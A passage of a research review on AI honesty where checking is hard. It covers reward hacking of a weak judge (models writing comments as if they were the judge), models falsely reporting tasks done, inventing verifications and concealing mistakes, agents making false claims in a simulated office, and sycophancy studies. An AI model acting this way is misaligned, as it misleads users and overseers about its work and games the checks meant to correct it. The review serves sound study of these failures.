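The trained model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

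When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the model learned to exploit it sooner. Adding a critic that argued against each solution slowed the decline. These results fit the idea that rewards go wrong faster when the judge is less able to check answers. But the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, whereas a judge of obscure facts can't work them out from first principles. The team hasn't yet tested tasks that lack checkable answers.

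*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a formula for when training will favour an answer that nobody checks. Suppose a model has to decide whether a program is correct. It can prove that there is a bug by giving an input on which the program fails, but it can't prove correctness the same way, since passing some tests doesn't rule out a bug elsewhere.

The researchers paid b points whenever the model called a program correct, without checking. They paid r points for reporting a bug with an input that really made the program fail, and nothing if the input didn't. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always earns b. The honest answer earns r only if the model finds a working input, which it does with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better if

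p × r > b, or pr/b > 1

One of their code models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. If r is 1, honesty earns that model more reward on average as long as the unchecked answer earns less than 0.735 points.

They tested the rule on two code models, on maths problems where answering "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, and on logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts. Honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run with pr/b above 1, though in some code runs it dipped almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped. It collapsed in most runs with pr/b well below 1.

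Runs slightly below 1 could survive with a real checker, because the model got better at producing valid proofs and p rose. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but ignored whether the proof was valid, so it couldn't teach the model to produce valid proofs. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended in between.

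Paying too much for proven bugs also caused trouble. At pr/b = 3, both code models labelled about half of correct programs as buggy.

This experiment also comes closest to testing for deception rather than ignorance. In ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer on the logic puzzles, a simple classifier that read the models' internal states still separated true conclusions from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The classifier was built before the training and had not been changed since. So the models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle while giving the same answer to both. It is less clear that they represented their false answers as false, because at its original cut-off the classifier would have labelled 55% to 98% of the false conclusions as true.

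The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, most conditions were run only once or twice, and the training deliberately rewarded unchecked claims. But developers who reward plausible answers about undocumented subjects do much the same thing unintentionally.

### Whether honesty carries over from checkable cases

If training provides no signal on cases that supervisors can't check, honesty about those cases has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from training on cases they can check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that honesty can't be guaranteed to carry over in this way, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

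In the paper's example, a model answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same readings but no record of sunshine. Training could produce a model that reports its own best estimate or one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. The two give the same answers and earn the same rewards on every question that the developers judge correctly, so training on those questions can't favor either one. Their answers differ only when the developers would be wrong, for instance about sunshine.

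The second model would be honest where the reference record is complete and unreliable where it is incomplete, and it would pass every test that relies on that record. But the theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out only certainty. It doesn't establish which of the two models training is more likely to produce, and it covers only methods that depend on the model's behaviour, so a method that examines the model's internal states might do better.

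Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit their factual errors when asked about them, and the honesty carried over to other situations. To find out why, the researchers collected hard questions that a model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They then trained it to call the correct answer true and its usual answer false. These labels matched the facts but not what the model represented as true, and most of the carry-over disappeared. When they trained it to endorse its own wrong answers instead, much of the carry-over returned.

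This suggests that training for honesty works best on subjects that both records cover well, where the answer key is likely to match what the model represents as true. On obscure subjects, training on even a perfect answer key could lead a model to give answers it represents as false. The experiment doesn't show whether honesty learned on famous subjects extends to obscure ones, because the researchers didn't compare subjects by how well documented they were.

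The habit that carries over from one kind of question to another may also be cruder than honesty. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much a training step on one kind of puzzle changed the model's answers to the other kind. Before training, a step changed those answers almost as much as it changed answers to the same kind. When the model learned to answer "it follows" on puzzles where that was right, it also became more likely to give that answer on puzzles where it was wrong. This is why honesty dipped early even in runs that later recovered.

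Training worked better in two stages, the first rewarding only valid proofs and the second also rewarding unchecked claims. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest, while the same model without the first stage fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Much of the benefit probably came from skill, because the first stage raised the model's rate of valid proofs from 66% to 77%, which was enough to make the honest answer the more rewarded one.

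## Whether models deceive more on work that is hard to check

If training rewards work that only looks good, we would expect models to misreport their work most when it is hardest to check. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks current models do this. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he describes his experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often ran as agents for long periods without supervision.

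One observer saw models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks that weren't routine software engineering and that a program couldn't easily check.

Once, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones and never added the ability to interrupt it. In its summary, the model described the old code as a way to preserve compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, got error messages, and reported that the task was done.

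This is one user's experience, not a controlled comparison. Greenblatt acknowledges he uses the models in an unusual way, which probably makes the problems more common and easier to see.

### Failing more or hiding more

Even if his impression is accurate, it doesn't establish that models are more inclined to deceive on hard-to-check work. The rate of false success reports is a product:

P(false report of success) = P(failure) × P(false report given failure)

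Suppose a model fails 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and hides half of its failures of each kind. It will falsely report success on 5% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The rate is six times higher on hard tasks, even though the model is equally likely to hide a failure on either kind. Greenblatt's hard-to-check tasks were often also difficult and long, and he doesn't have the counts needed to separate these factors.

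Automatic tests also complicate the comparison. A model that can run them can detect and fix its failures before it reports. On a task without tests, it may not detect them. A model could therefore give more false reports on hard-to-check work because it missed its own failures, even if it has no tendency to exploit a weak overseer.

Greenblatt has some evidence that the models were aware of problems they hadn't reported, since they often admitted a problem as soon as he asked about it. For example, when he asked a model to show him samples from a dataset it had built, it didn't mention that the questions gave away part of the answer, but it pointed this out immediately when he asked if it noticed any issues. The model may have been withholding the flaw, or it may not have looked for one until his question prompted it to.

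### Seeking apparent success

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that graders in training rewarded work that looked successful on tasks they couldn't check well, and that the models learned a collection of habits that make work look good. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct, clear and obviously intentional lie. He attributes much of the behaviour to motivated reasoning, or reasoning biased towards a conclusion that suits the reasoner.

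An AI company employee, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted that the behaviour was more common than he had thought but found it less frightening than the kinds of misalignment people used to predict. He argued that current models don't strategically undermine their training or cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't cover them up. The employee also noted that early versions of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in rare cases taken active steps to conceal mistakes.

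Asking a model to check its work doesn't always reveal problems, either. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help. After Claude had stopped finding errors when he asked it to double-check, Schwartz discovered that it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the variations seemed too large, and had adjusted the curve to look smoother.

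Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that lack of ability may be the more serious problem. A model that tries hard but can't solve a problem may produce a solution that looks good both to people and to itself.

A little evidence supports the proposed cause. One researcher in the comments described a simple word game in which training taught models to exaggerate how good their answers were, usually without mentioning this in their written reasoning. The word game doesn't show that a fallible grader caused the behaviour in Claude's case.

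Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he thought similar behaviour very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work. A commenter replied that some of this work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate in six months, and developers could train on those delayed results.

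### Incidents and rates in developers' reports

Developers describe some cases in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports a test in which an automated auditor gave an early version of the model fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its team that studies how models work internally. The model drew on what it already knew to tell the user that this research was making interesting progress, and didn't mention the search results. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the card, adds that the testers had told the model the user wouldn't see the search results.

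Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity with a tool that breaks it into millions of features, many of which researchers can interpret. The active features included ones associated with ignoring planted instructions, "holding back one's true thoughts" and fake explanations. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the results as fake and had represented its silence as concealment.

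This is unusually direct evidence about a model's internal state, but it has limits. Another feature that Anthropic associated with fraud and deception was also active during harmless role-play, so a feature's label isn't proof that a model is deceiving anyone. The model's answer may also have been true as far as it could tell, though it misled the user by implying that the search supported it. Anthropic's training had encouraged models to leave out text they suspected was planted, and the model did the same in other transcripts, so it might have stayed silent even if the user could see the results.

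Claims about a model's own actions are easier to interpret, because the model normally has a log of what it has done. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted a case from the Opus 4.7 system card in which Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a later card, lists a model that falsely said it was looking after proposed code changes, and one that invented a verification. Ignorance is a poor explanation for such claims, although a model can lose track of a long log.

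Measured rates of dishonesty have fallen a lot. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a later card, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

But these rates, like published error rates, come from work that somebody could check, and a single average can't show whether the rate rises as checking gets harder. The June card also covers ordinary use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card draws on 886 sessions inside Anthropic and describes Mythos 5 skipping verification steps that take little effort and presenting guesses as facts.

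### The missing record of beliefs

Testing a model for deception requires knowing what the model represents as true, which researchers usually call its belief. Nobody has a record of a model's beliefs, so researchers have to infer them.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal states, gives several grounds for attributing a belief to a model. One is that the model does well on training data that it could predict only by having learned the fact. For well-known facts, the study puts little weight on which model is being tested, since almost any model will have learned them. That is reasonable, but it means researchers can establish beliefs most easily where the training record is complete.

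Another way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, but *Did you lie?* warns that the question can change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does little harm, but supplying part of the answer might change what the model believes. The paper's appendix on the subject doesn't claim that any single method is enough.

The best-known test that works by questioning the model is MASK, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally and record the answer as its belief. They then ask again under pressure, for example by having the model act as a publicist whose client would prefer a different answer. If the two answers conflict, they count the model as dishonest. This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that believes a chemist was born in Leeds but says York under pressure has been dishonest, even if York is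 correct.

Recent models are mostly honest as measured by MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives honesty rates, averaged over MASK's questions, of 95.4% for Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6. The method works best when the model has a stable belief to contradict.

Models often have no settled answer to questions about obscure subjects. If a model guesses at random among four birthplaces each time it is asked, it will contradict its earlier answer 75% of the time, even without pressure to lie. A researcher who counts every contradiction as a lie will therefore find a lot of deception on obscure subjects even if there is none. Asking the neutral question twice would show how often the answer changes without pressure.

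Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran into this problem while building a dataset of lies at Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, several of them based on MASK. In the sycophancy tests, a user's hint sometimes changed the answer at random, but their first labels counted any change towards the user's view as sycophantic.

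Hopkins and colleagues then had GPT-5 review the examples with full information about the right answers. It changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in tests of whether models favour statements attributed to themselves. The new labels are probably better but still uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, and the annotator checked no more than ten in each. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

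One of their labelling rules matters a lot for poorly documented subjects. The judge should prefer "not lie" if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim. This avoids accusing an ignorant model of lying. But if a model invents a medal for an obscure chemist while representing the claim as false, and no document mentions her medals, the judge should also prefer "not lie".

Gaps in the two records bias the labels in opposite directions. Gaps in the training record make a model's answers unstable, which can look like lying, while gaps in the reference record leave lies uncontradicted. A comparison of well and poorly documented subjects could therefore show a higher deception rate on either, even if the model deceives equally often on both.

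Smith and colleagues' *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises further doubts about such labels. Some misleading answers may be reflexes, just as a stick insect causes false beliefs without planning to. Role-play is another difficulty. A model playing a publicist may represent its answer as what the character would say, or it may represent different things as true while it plays the part.

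Researchers can also train a model to hold a false belief and conceal it, but then they can't easily confirm the training worked. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For instance, a model that secretly represents its user as a woman may give that user different advice. This is promising for some beliefs, but a belief about a chemist's birthday affects almost nothing else a model does.

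If a model will admit to lying, an overseer may not need labels showing which statements are lies. Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they, or the AI in a transcript, had lied. With simple prompts, the large model Qwen3-235B separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80. Training Gemma models raised the average to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Qwen's result depends on labels that mostly require evidence against the claim, so it is a poor guide to lies that no available evidence contradicts.

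### Agents that argue their doubts away

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with beliefs by giving the model the relevant facts during the test. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) did this in a simulated office where AI agents assigned work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. Either Alice or Carol had to join him on a project, but both wanted the other project, for which they were less well prepared.

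The agents could read these private messages but had instructions not to reveal them, and other agents kept asking them for reasons. An agent could mislead its colleagues, reveal the messages, refuse to explain, or give up the preferred project. It had no instruction to deceive. The researchers could check each claim against the messages the agent had read, but most of the colleagues it was talking to couldn't.

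Across seven models with downloadable weights, 135 of 140 agents tried to avoid Bob:

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim after acknowledging in its reasoning that it was false | 20 |
| Made a false claim without acknowledging this, after reading the fact that contradicted it | 21 |
| Made no false claim, but gave a true consideration in place of its real reason | 66 |
| None of these | 28 |

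The share of agents that deceived is 15% if only the first row counts as deception, 30% if the second row is included, and 79% if the third is as well. The 21 agents in the second row are the hardest to classify, because they may have been confused about what they had read rather than deceptive.

Confusion can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because a confused agent should make the same mistake whether or not it has a motive. In a related experiment, Alice's agent could accept another meeting at the only time Bob was free and then cite it as a reason not to join his project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually offered to move the other meeting.

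Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from deception. In 18 of the 20 cases where an agent acknowledged that its claim was false, it argued the doubt away before sending the message. In 12 of them, it came to treat the claim as true. For example, Carol's agent first reasoned that calling her strong for the project would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that doing so was "not a lie".

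Whether such an agent deceived anyone therefore depends on when a researcher measures its belief. Its colleagues are misinformed either way, but a lie detector that reads the agent's state as it sends the message might not flag it. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an agent that seems to persuade itself may not have done so.

Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. Of 100 agents, 30 made false claims with this instruction and 28 without it, while the number who did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. That increase is small, but if it is real, the instruction mainly made the deception harder to see in the agents' reasoning.

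Taraz and colleagues tested a single scenario and don't claim that the rates they found apply elsewhere. Their results are good evidence that models sometimes mislead people about facts they have in front of them, but weak evidence that models do so because nobody can check, since the main experiments didn't vary how likely a check was.

### Changing only the expectation of a check

The researchers did vary the agents' motive. 38% of agents avoided deception without any instruction about confidentiality, compared with about 20% when given one. A similar experiment could vary whether agents expect a check by giving them all the same task and messages but telling half that a manager would later compare their claims with those messages. The researchers would know the truth in both groups, so a difference in false claims couldn't come from their ability to detect them. However, telling an agent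 that nobody will check might make it suspect a test and behave differently.

This experiment would help distinguish two explanations. If models weigh the chance of being caught, announcing a check should reduce false claims. If Greenblatt is right that they follow habits from training, the announcement might change little, and false claims would depend more on whether graders could check that kind of work during training. A researcher would therefore also need to vary the kind of work while keeping its difficulty the same.

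## Sycophancy on questions with no checkable answer

We might expect sycophancy to be worst on questions that nobody can check, but "nobody can check" could mean three things. The model may be unsure, as with a disease its training data barely mentions. The user may be unable to check, as when a patient asks about a drug interaction that any pharmacist could confirm. Or no agreed answer may exist, as when two friends argue about whether it was rude to leave a party early.

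A model is unsure mainly because the training record has gaps, while a user who can't check an answer is missing part of the reference record. In the argument about the party, no record could settle the matter. These three conditions often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

### When the model is unsure

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how seven models' uncertainty affects their willingness to change an answer. They asked each multiple-choice question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of the answers:

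H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the samples that gave each answer. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Guo and colleagues counted a model as certain only when H was 0.

They then had the model choose among four options, offered it a fifth that was always wrong, and asked it to decide between its first choice and the new one. The table shows how often models switched:

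| Model and subject | All questions | Certain | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medical diagnosis | 52.3% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 17.1% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 20.4% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

Guo and colleagues use "pure sycophancy" for cases where a model switches its answer despite being certain, and argue that the usual tests overstate it by including cases where the model was unsure. Correcting for this lowers Qwen's measured sycophancy on medical diagnosis by only 3.4 points. Judging from its figures, Qwen was unsure on about 19% of the questions, and roughly three-quarters of its switches happened when it was certain. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, more than half of the switches happened when it was unsure.

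An unsure model that switches to a suggested answer may not be sycophantic. The suggestion is some evidence, and a model that knows little should give it some weight. A model with no preference between the two options would also switch half the time by chance.

A model's certainty also doesn't mean that it was right. Huang and colleagues found that small models often repeat the same wrong name, and Guo and colleagues didn't separate right first answers from wrong ones. In some of the "pure" cases, the model may therefore have switched from one wrong answer to another.

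Switching also depends on who makes the suggestion. On economics questions, attributing the suggestion to a panel of senior economists made Qwen and Mistral switch more, even when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, the attribution only changed how switching rose with uncertainty.

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, compared subjects instead. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time adding a false claim from a supposed expert. The follow rate is the share of second answers that matched the claim:

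| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| International law | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| College mathematics | 88.9% | 2.0% |
| Abstract algebra | 85.9% | 2.0% |
| Elementary mathematics | 43.0% | 0.0% |

Celebi and colleagues conclude that models comply most where they are least certain. GPT-4 followed false claims far more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, but it followed them almost as often in college mathematics and abstract algebra, where a proof can settle the answer. Whether an answer can be checked therefore explains little of GPT-4's pattern. Uncertainty doesn't neatly explain it either, since baseline accuracy in international law was 85%.

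The GPT-5 column is even weaker evidence about sycophancy. GPT-5's second answer matched the false claim on 47 questions, but on 35 of them it had already given that wrong answer before seeing the claim. Only 12 of 1,302 answers changed to match the expert. The differences between subjects may mostly reflect where GPT-5 was already wrong.

The wording of the claims also varied. In abstract algebra, the expert was a mathematics professor with 15 years of research experience, while in global facts it was someone who had "extensively researched this topic". Because every question has an answer key, the study can't show what happens when there is no agreed answer.

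### When no agreed answer exists

Advice is the usual example of a question without an answer key. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. They gave 11 models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice that people had already answered, and had GPT-4o label both sets of replies:

| The reply | Models | People |
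|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These differences are large, but the human replies don't establish what the right answer is. One user, a woman with a baby, asked how to be more confident when making new friends. A person suggested a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek first told her that her feelings were completely normal. The person's reply is blunter and perhaps more useful, but DeepSeek's isn't false. Some of the gap may be a difference in manners, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of affirmation depends on the person and the culture.

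Their best test avoids this problem by telling the same story from both sides. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post from the other person's point of view, then asked each model whether the narrator was at fault in each version. If a model clears both narrators, it is siding with whoever tells the story, and a researcher can see this without deciding who was right.

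On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. But the models could choose between only two verdicts, so clearing both narrators was also the only way to answer that nobody was at fault.

The rewriting also caused errors. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the second person did wrong, the model can reasonably clear that person. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it was still substantial. Wang also found that changing the prompt had more effect when the model was already uncertain, so the first condition matters even when there is no agreed answer.

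Newer models still do this. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same kinds of conflict. It compared the developer interface, which most researchers use, with the consumer app. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts in the developer interface, but only 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A model's published rate may therefore be a poor guide to what its users see.

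GPT-5's 22% in the forum conflicts and the 12 answers it changed in PARROT measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that models flatter more when there is no right answer. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on SycEval, a test of factual answers under pressure, but as the least on ELEPHANT. A model's behaviour on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on the other.

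### When the user cannot check

None of these experiments varied what the user could check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers a theory of how checking could affect sycophancy even if nobody rewards agreement.

Suppose a user thinks her business is worth £100,000 and asks a model to value it.

1. The model has noisy evidence, which by itself points to £200,000. It combines this with the user's estimate, and its precision is the weight it gives the evidence, from 0 to 1.
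2. The company advertises a precision of 0.9, which it may have measured on other subjects. In this domain, the model's precision may be only 0.5. A model as good as advertised would answer £190,000, but the less precise model's honest answer is £150,000.
3. The company chooses a reporting policy in advance, which determines how the less precise model turns its own estimate into an answer. The user knows the policy but not which of the two models she has.
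4. The user may check the answer, which reveals the true value. She then revises her belief about which model she has.
5. The company chooses the policy that leaves her, on average, most confident that the model is as good as advertised.

An answer, for example £130,000, is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's starting view than the model's own estimate is. An answer, for example £170,000, is exaggerated if it is farther from the user's starting view than that estimate is.

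The company's best policy minimises this loss:

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α(r − t)²]/(2v)

- D(Q‖P) measures how differently the less precise model's answers are distributed from those of the advertised model. It is zero if the distributions are the same.
- α is the probability that the user checks a given answer, and E means the average over all answers.
- D₀ is the average cost to the model's reputation of a check on an honest answer.
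- r − t is the difference between the answer and the model's own estimate.
- v is the variance of the true value around the advertised model's answer.

A check hurts even an honest model if it is less precise than advertised, because the truth tends to land farther from its answers. With β_H for the advertised precision and β_L for the domain precision,

D₀ = ½[(1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H) − 1 − ln((1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H))]

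For 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so D₀ = ½(5 − 1 − ln 5) ≈ 1.2. The log odds fall by this amount, so a check with an average effect divides the odds by about 3.3. A user who started out 50% confident that the model was as good as advertised would end up about 23% confident.

If the user checks each answer with the same probability, the second term is the same whatever the policy. The company then has a reason to exaggerate, because the advertised model gives more weight to its evidence and its answers are therefore more spread out. The less precise model's answers have to be exaggerated to match that spread. Without any checks, the best policy multiplies each departure from the user's view by √(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.34, which turns £150,000 into about £167,000. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. Even if she checks every answer, the multiplier is about 1.07 and the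 answer about £153,000.

If the user checks surprising answers more often, a habit related to the confirmation bias of judges, answers near her own view bring fewer costly checks. The company's calculation weights each answer relative to how often the advertised model would give it. An answer she is certain to check gets e^(−1.2), or about 30%, of the weight of one she never checks. This shifts the best policy towards answers that match what she already believes.

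A condition in the paper implies that, for the precisions in the example, some sycophancy is guaranteed if the user checks fewer than about 75% of the least surprising answers and her probability of checking rises steeply enough to near certainty for surprising ones. The best policy may still exaggerate answers far from her view. In the paper's own numerical example, with precisions of 0.97 and 0.3, the best policy pulls about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user and exaggerates the rest.

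In this theory, sycophancy arises only when a user can check answers and checks some more often than others. A user who can't check anything therefore gets no sycophancy, although this is when the best policy exaggerates most. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that sycophancy is simply a consequence of poor checking.

Sycophancy also vanishes as domain precision falls to zero. If a model with no useful evidence answered honestly, it would repeat the user's view every time. The advertised model would sometimes disagree, so constant agreement would reveal the model's ignorance, and its best policy is to vary its answers. On very poorly documented subjects, the theory predicts bold answers, which would look more like fabrication than flattery.

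Sycophancy also vanishes as domain precision approaches advertised precision, so it is greatest at some intermediate domain precision and doesn't always weaken as the model knows less. If advertised precision is high enough, the model shifts its answers further towards the user on the less certain of two subjects, relative to how much its honest answers vary.

The second awkward result seems to conflict with the experiments of Guo and colleagues, in which unsure models usually gave way more. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of sycophancy. In the theory, a model that knows nothing isn't sycophantic when it agrees with the user, because the user's view is its best estimate. The experiments count every switch as sycophancy, including any that the user's suggestion justified. But the theory also predicts that an ignorant model will disagree boldly, and the experiments show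 no sign of this.

The theory is best treated as only a possible mechanism. Cheng and Reshidi don't test it on real models. It assumes that users know the company's reporting policy and revise their beliefs perfectly, which few do. Developers don't solve the theory's equation, though training on users' reactions might push a model in the same direction. The theory also requires a check that reveals a true value, so it doesn't cover questions such as who was right in a quarrel.

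### Preference data and earlier training

A more common explanation is that people reward agreement during preference training, such as RLHF. Raters who see only part of what happened can reward misleading answers by mistake, but raters may still prefer agreement even when they see everything.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of this in published preference data. When users asked for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Similarly, 58% of the preferred answers avoided direct guidance, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. These gaps are small, but training can amplify a small preference.

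Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation more directly. They measured sycophancy after each main stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Between pretraining and preference training, these models learn to imitate example conversations. The table shows average scores across the three models:

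| Test | After pretraining | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy, from ELEPHANT | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. At the end of the imitation stage, every model scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training.

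On average, training after pretraining made these models less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to agree with opinions and flatter people seeking advice. This fits the idea that sycophancy is most likely to persist where there is no answer key to correct it. The evidence is rough, because pretrained models often produce malformed replies and the three tests use different scales.

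One result also suggests that training with checkable rewards doesn't prevent sycophancy on matters of opinion. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the last stage, after preference training. That stage used rewards that could be verified automatically.

Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the imitation stage, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

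But much of the imitation data came from other AI models that had already been through preference training. The small models may have inherited a tendency to agree that larger models had learned from human raters. The study is good evidence that fixing preference training alone won't remove sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that preferences didn't cause it.

### Confounds in sycophancy tests

All these comparisons depend on tests that may be measuring something else. SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used for the first row of the table, reports that models yield more to objections made before they answer than to objections made afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the two kinds of objection also differed in content. In the weaker versions, the early objection proposed a specific answer, while the late one only told the model it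 was wrong.

Naming an answer in a late objection raised the follow rate by 14 to 49 points across five combinations of model and question format. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations, where models gave way more often to late objections than to earlier ones.

Some of the naming effect comes from how the follow rate is defined. It counts answers that match the one the researchers chose for the user to propose, and a model that hasn't been told that answer can match it only by chance or by working it out. The original comparison had the same flaw, so this is not a defense of it.

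Researchers often tell a model to reply with a single letter so that a program can grade the answer, and where they put this instruction can change the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The wording also changed slightly, but in a later test with identical wording, moving the instruction again affected one model and not another. Gupta and colleagues tested only small models and audited only one benchmark, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

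They recommend that researchers report harmful changes of answer, from right to wrong, separately from helpful ones. This matters especially for poorly documented subjects, where models start out wrong more often. When a late objection included a suggested answer, Qwen2.5-3B adopted a wrong suggestion in 43.5% of cases where its earlier answer had been right, and a correct suggestion in 77.8% of cases where its earlier answer had been wrong.

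Suppose those two rates are the same for every subject. If the model is initially right on 90% of questions about a well documented subject, its overall follow rate will be about 47% (0.9 × 43.5% + 0.1 × 77.8%). If it is initially right on only 40% of questions about an obscure subject, the rate will be about 64%. The model would seem much more sycophantic on the obscure subject, even though it was no more likely to abandon a right answer there and most of the extra agreement would be corrections.

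## Debate and other help for judges who lack the facts

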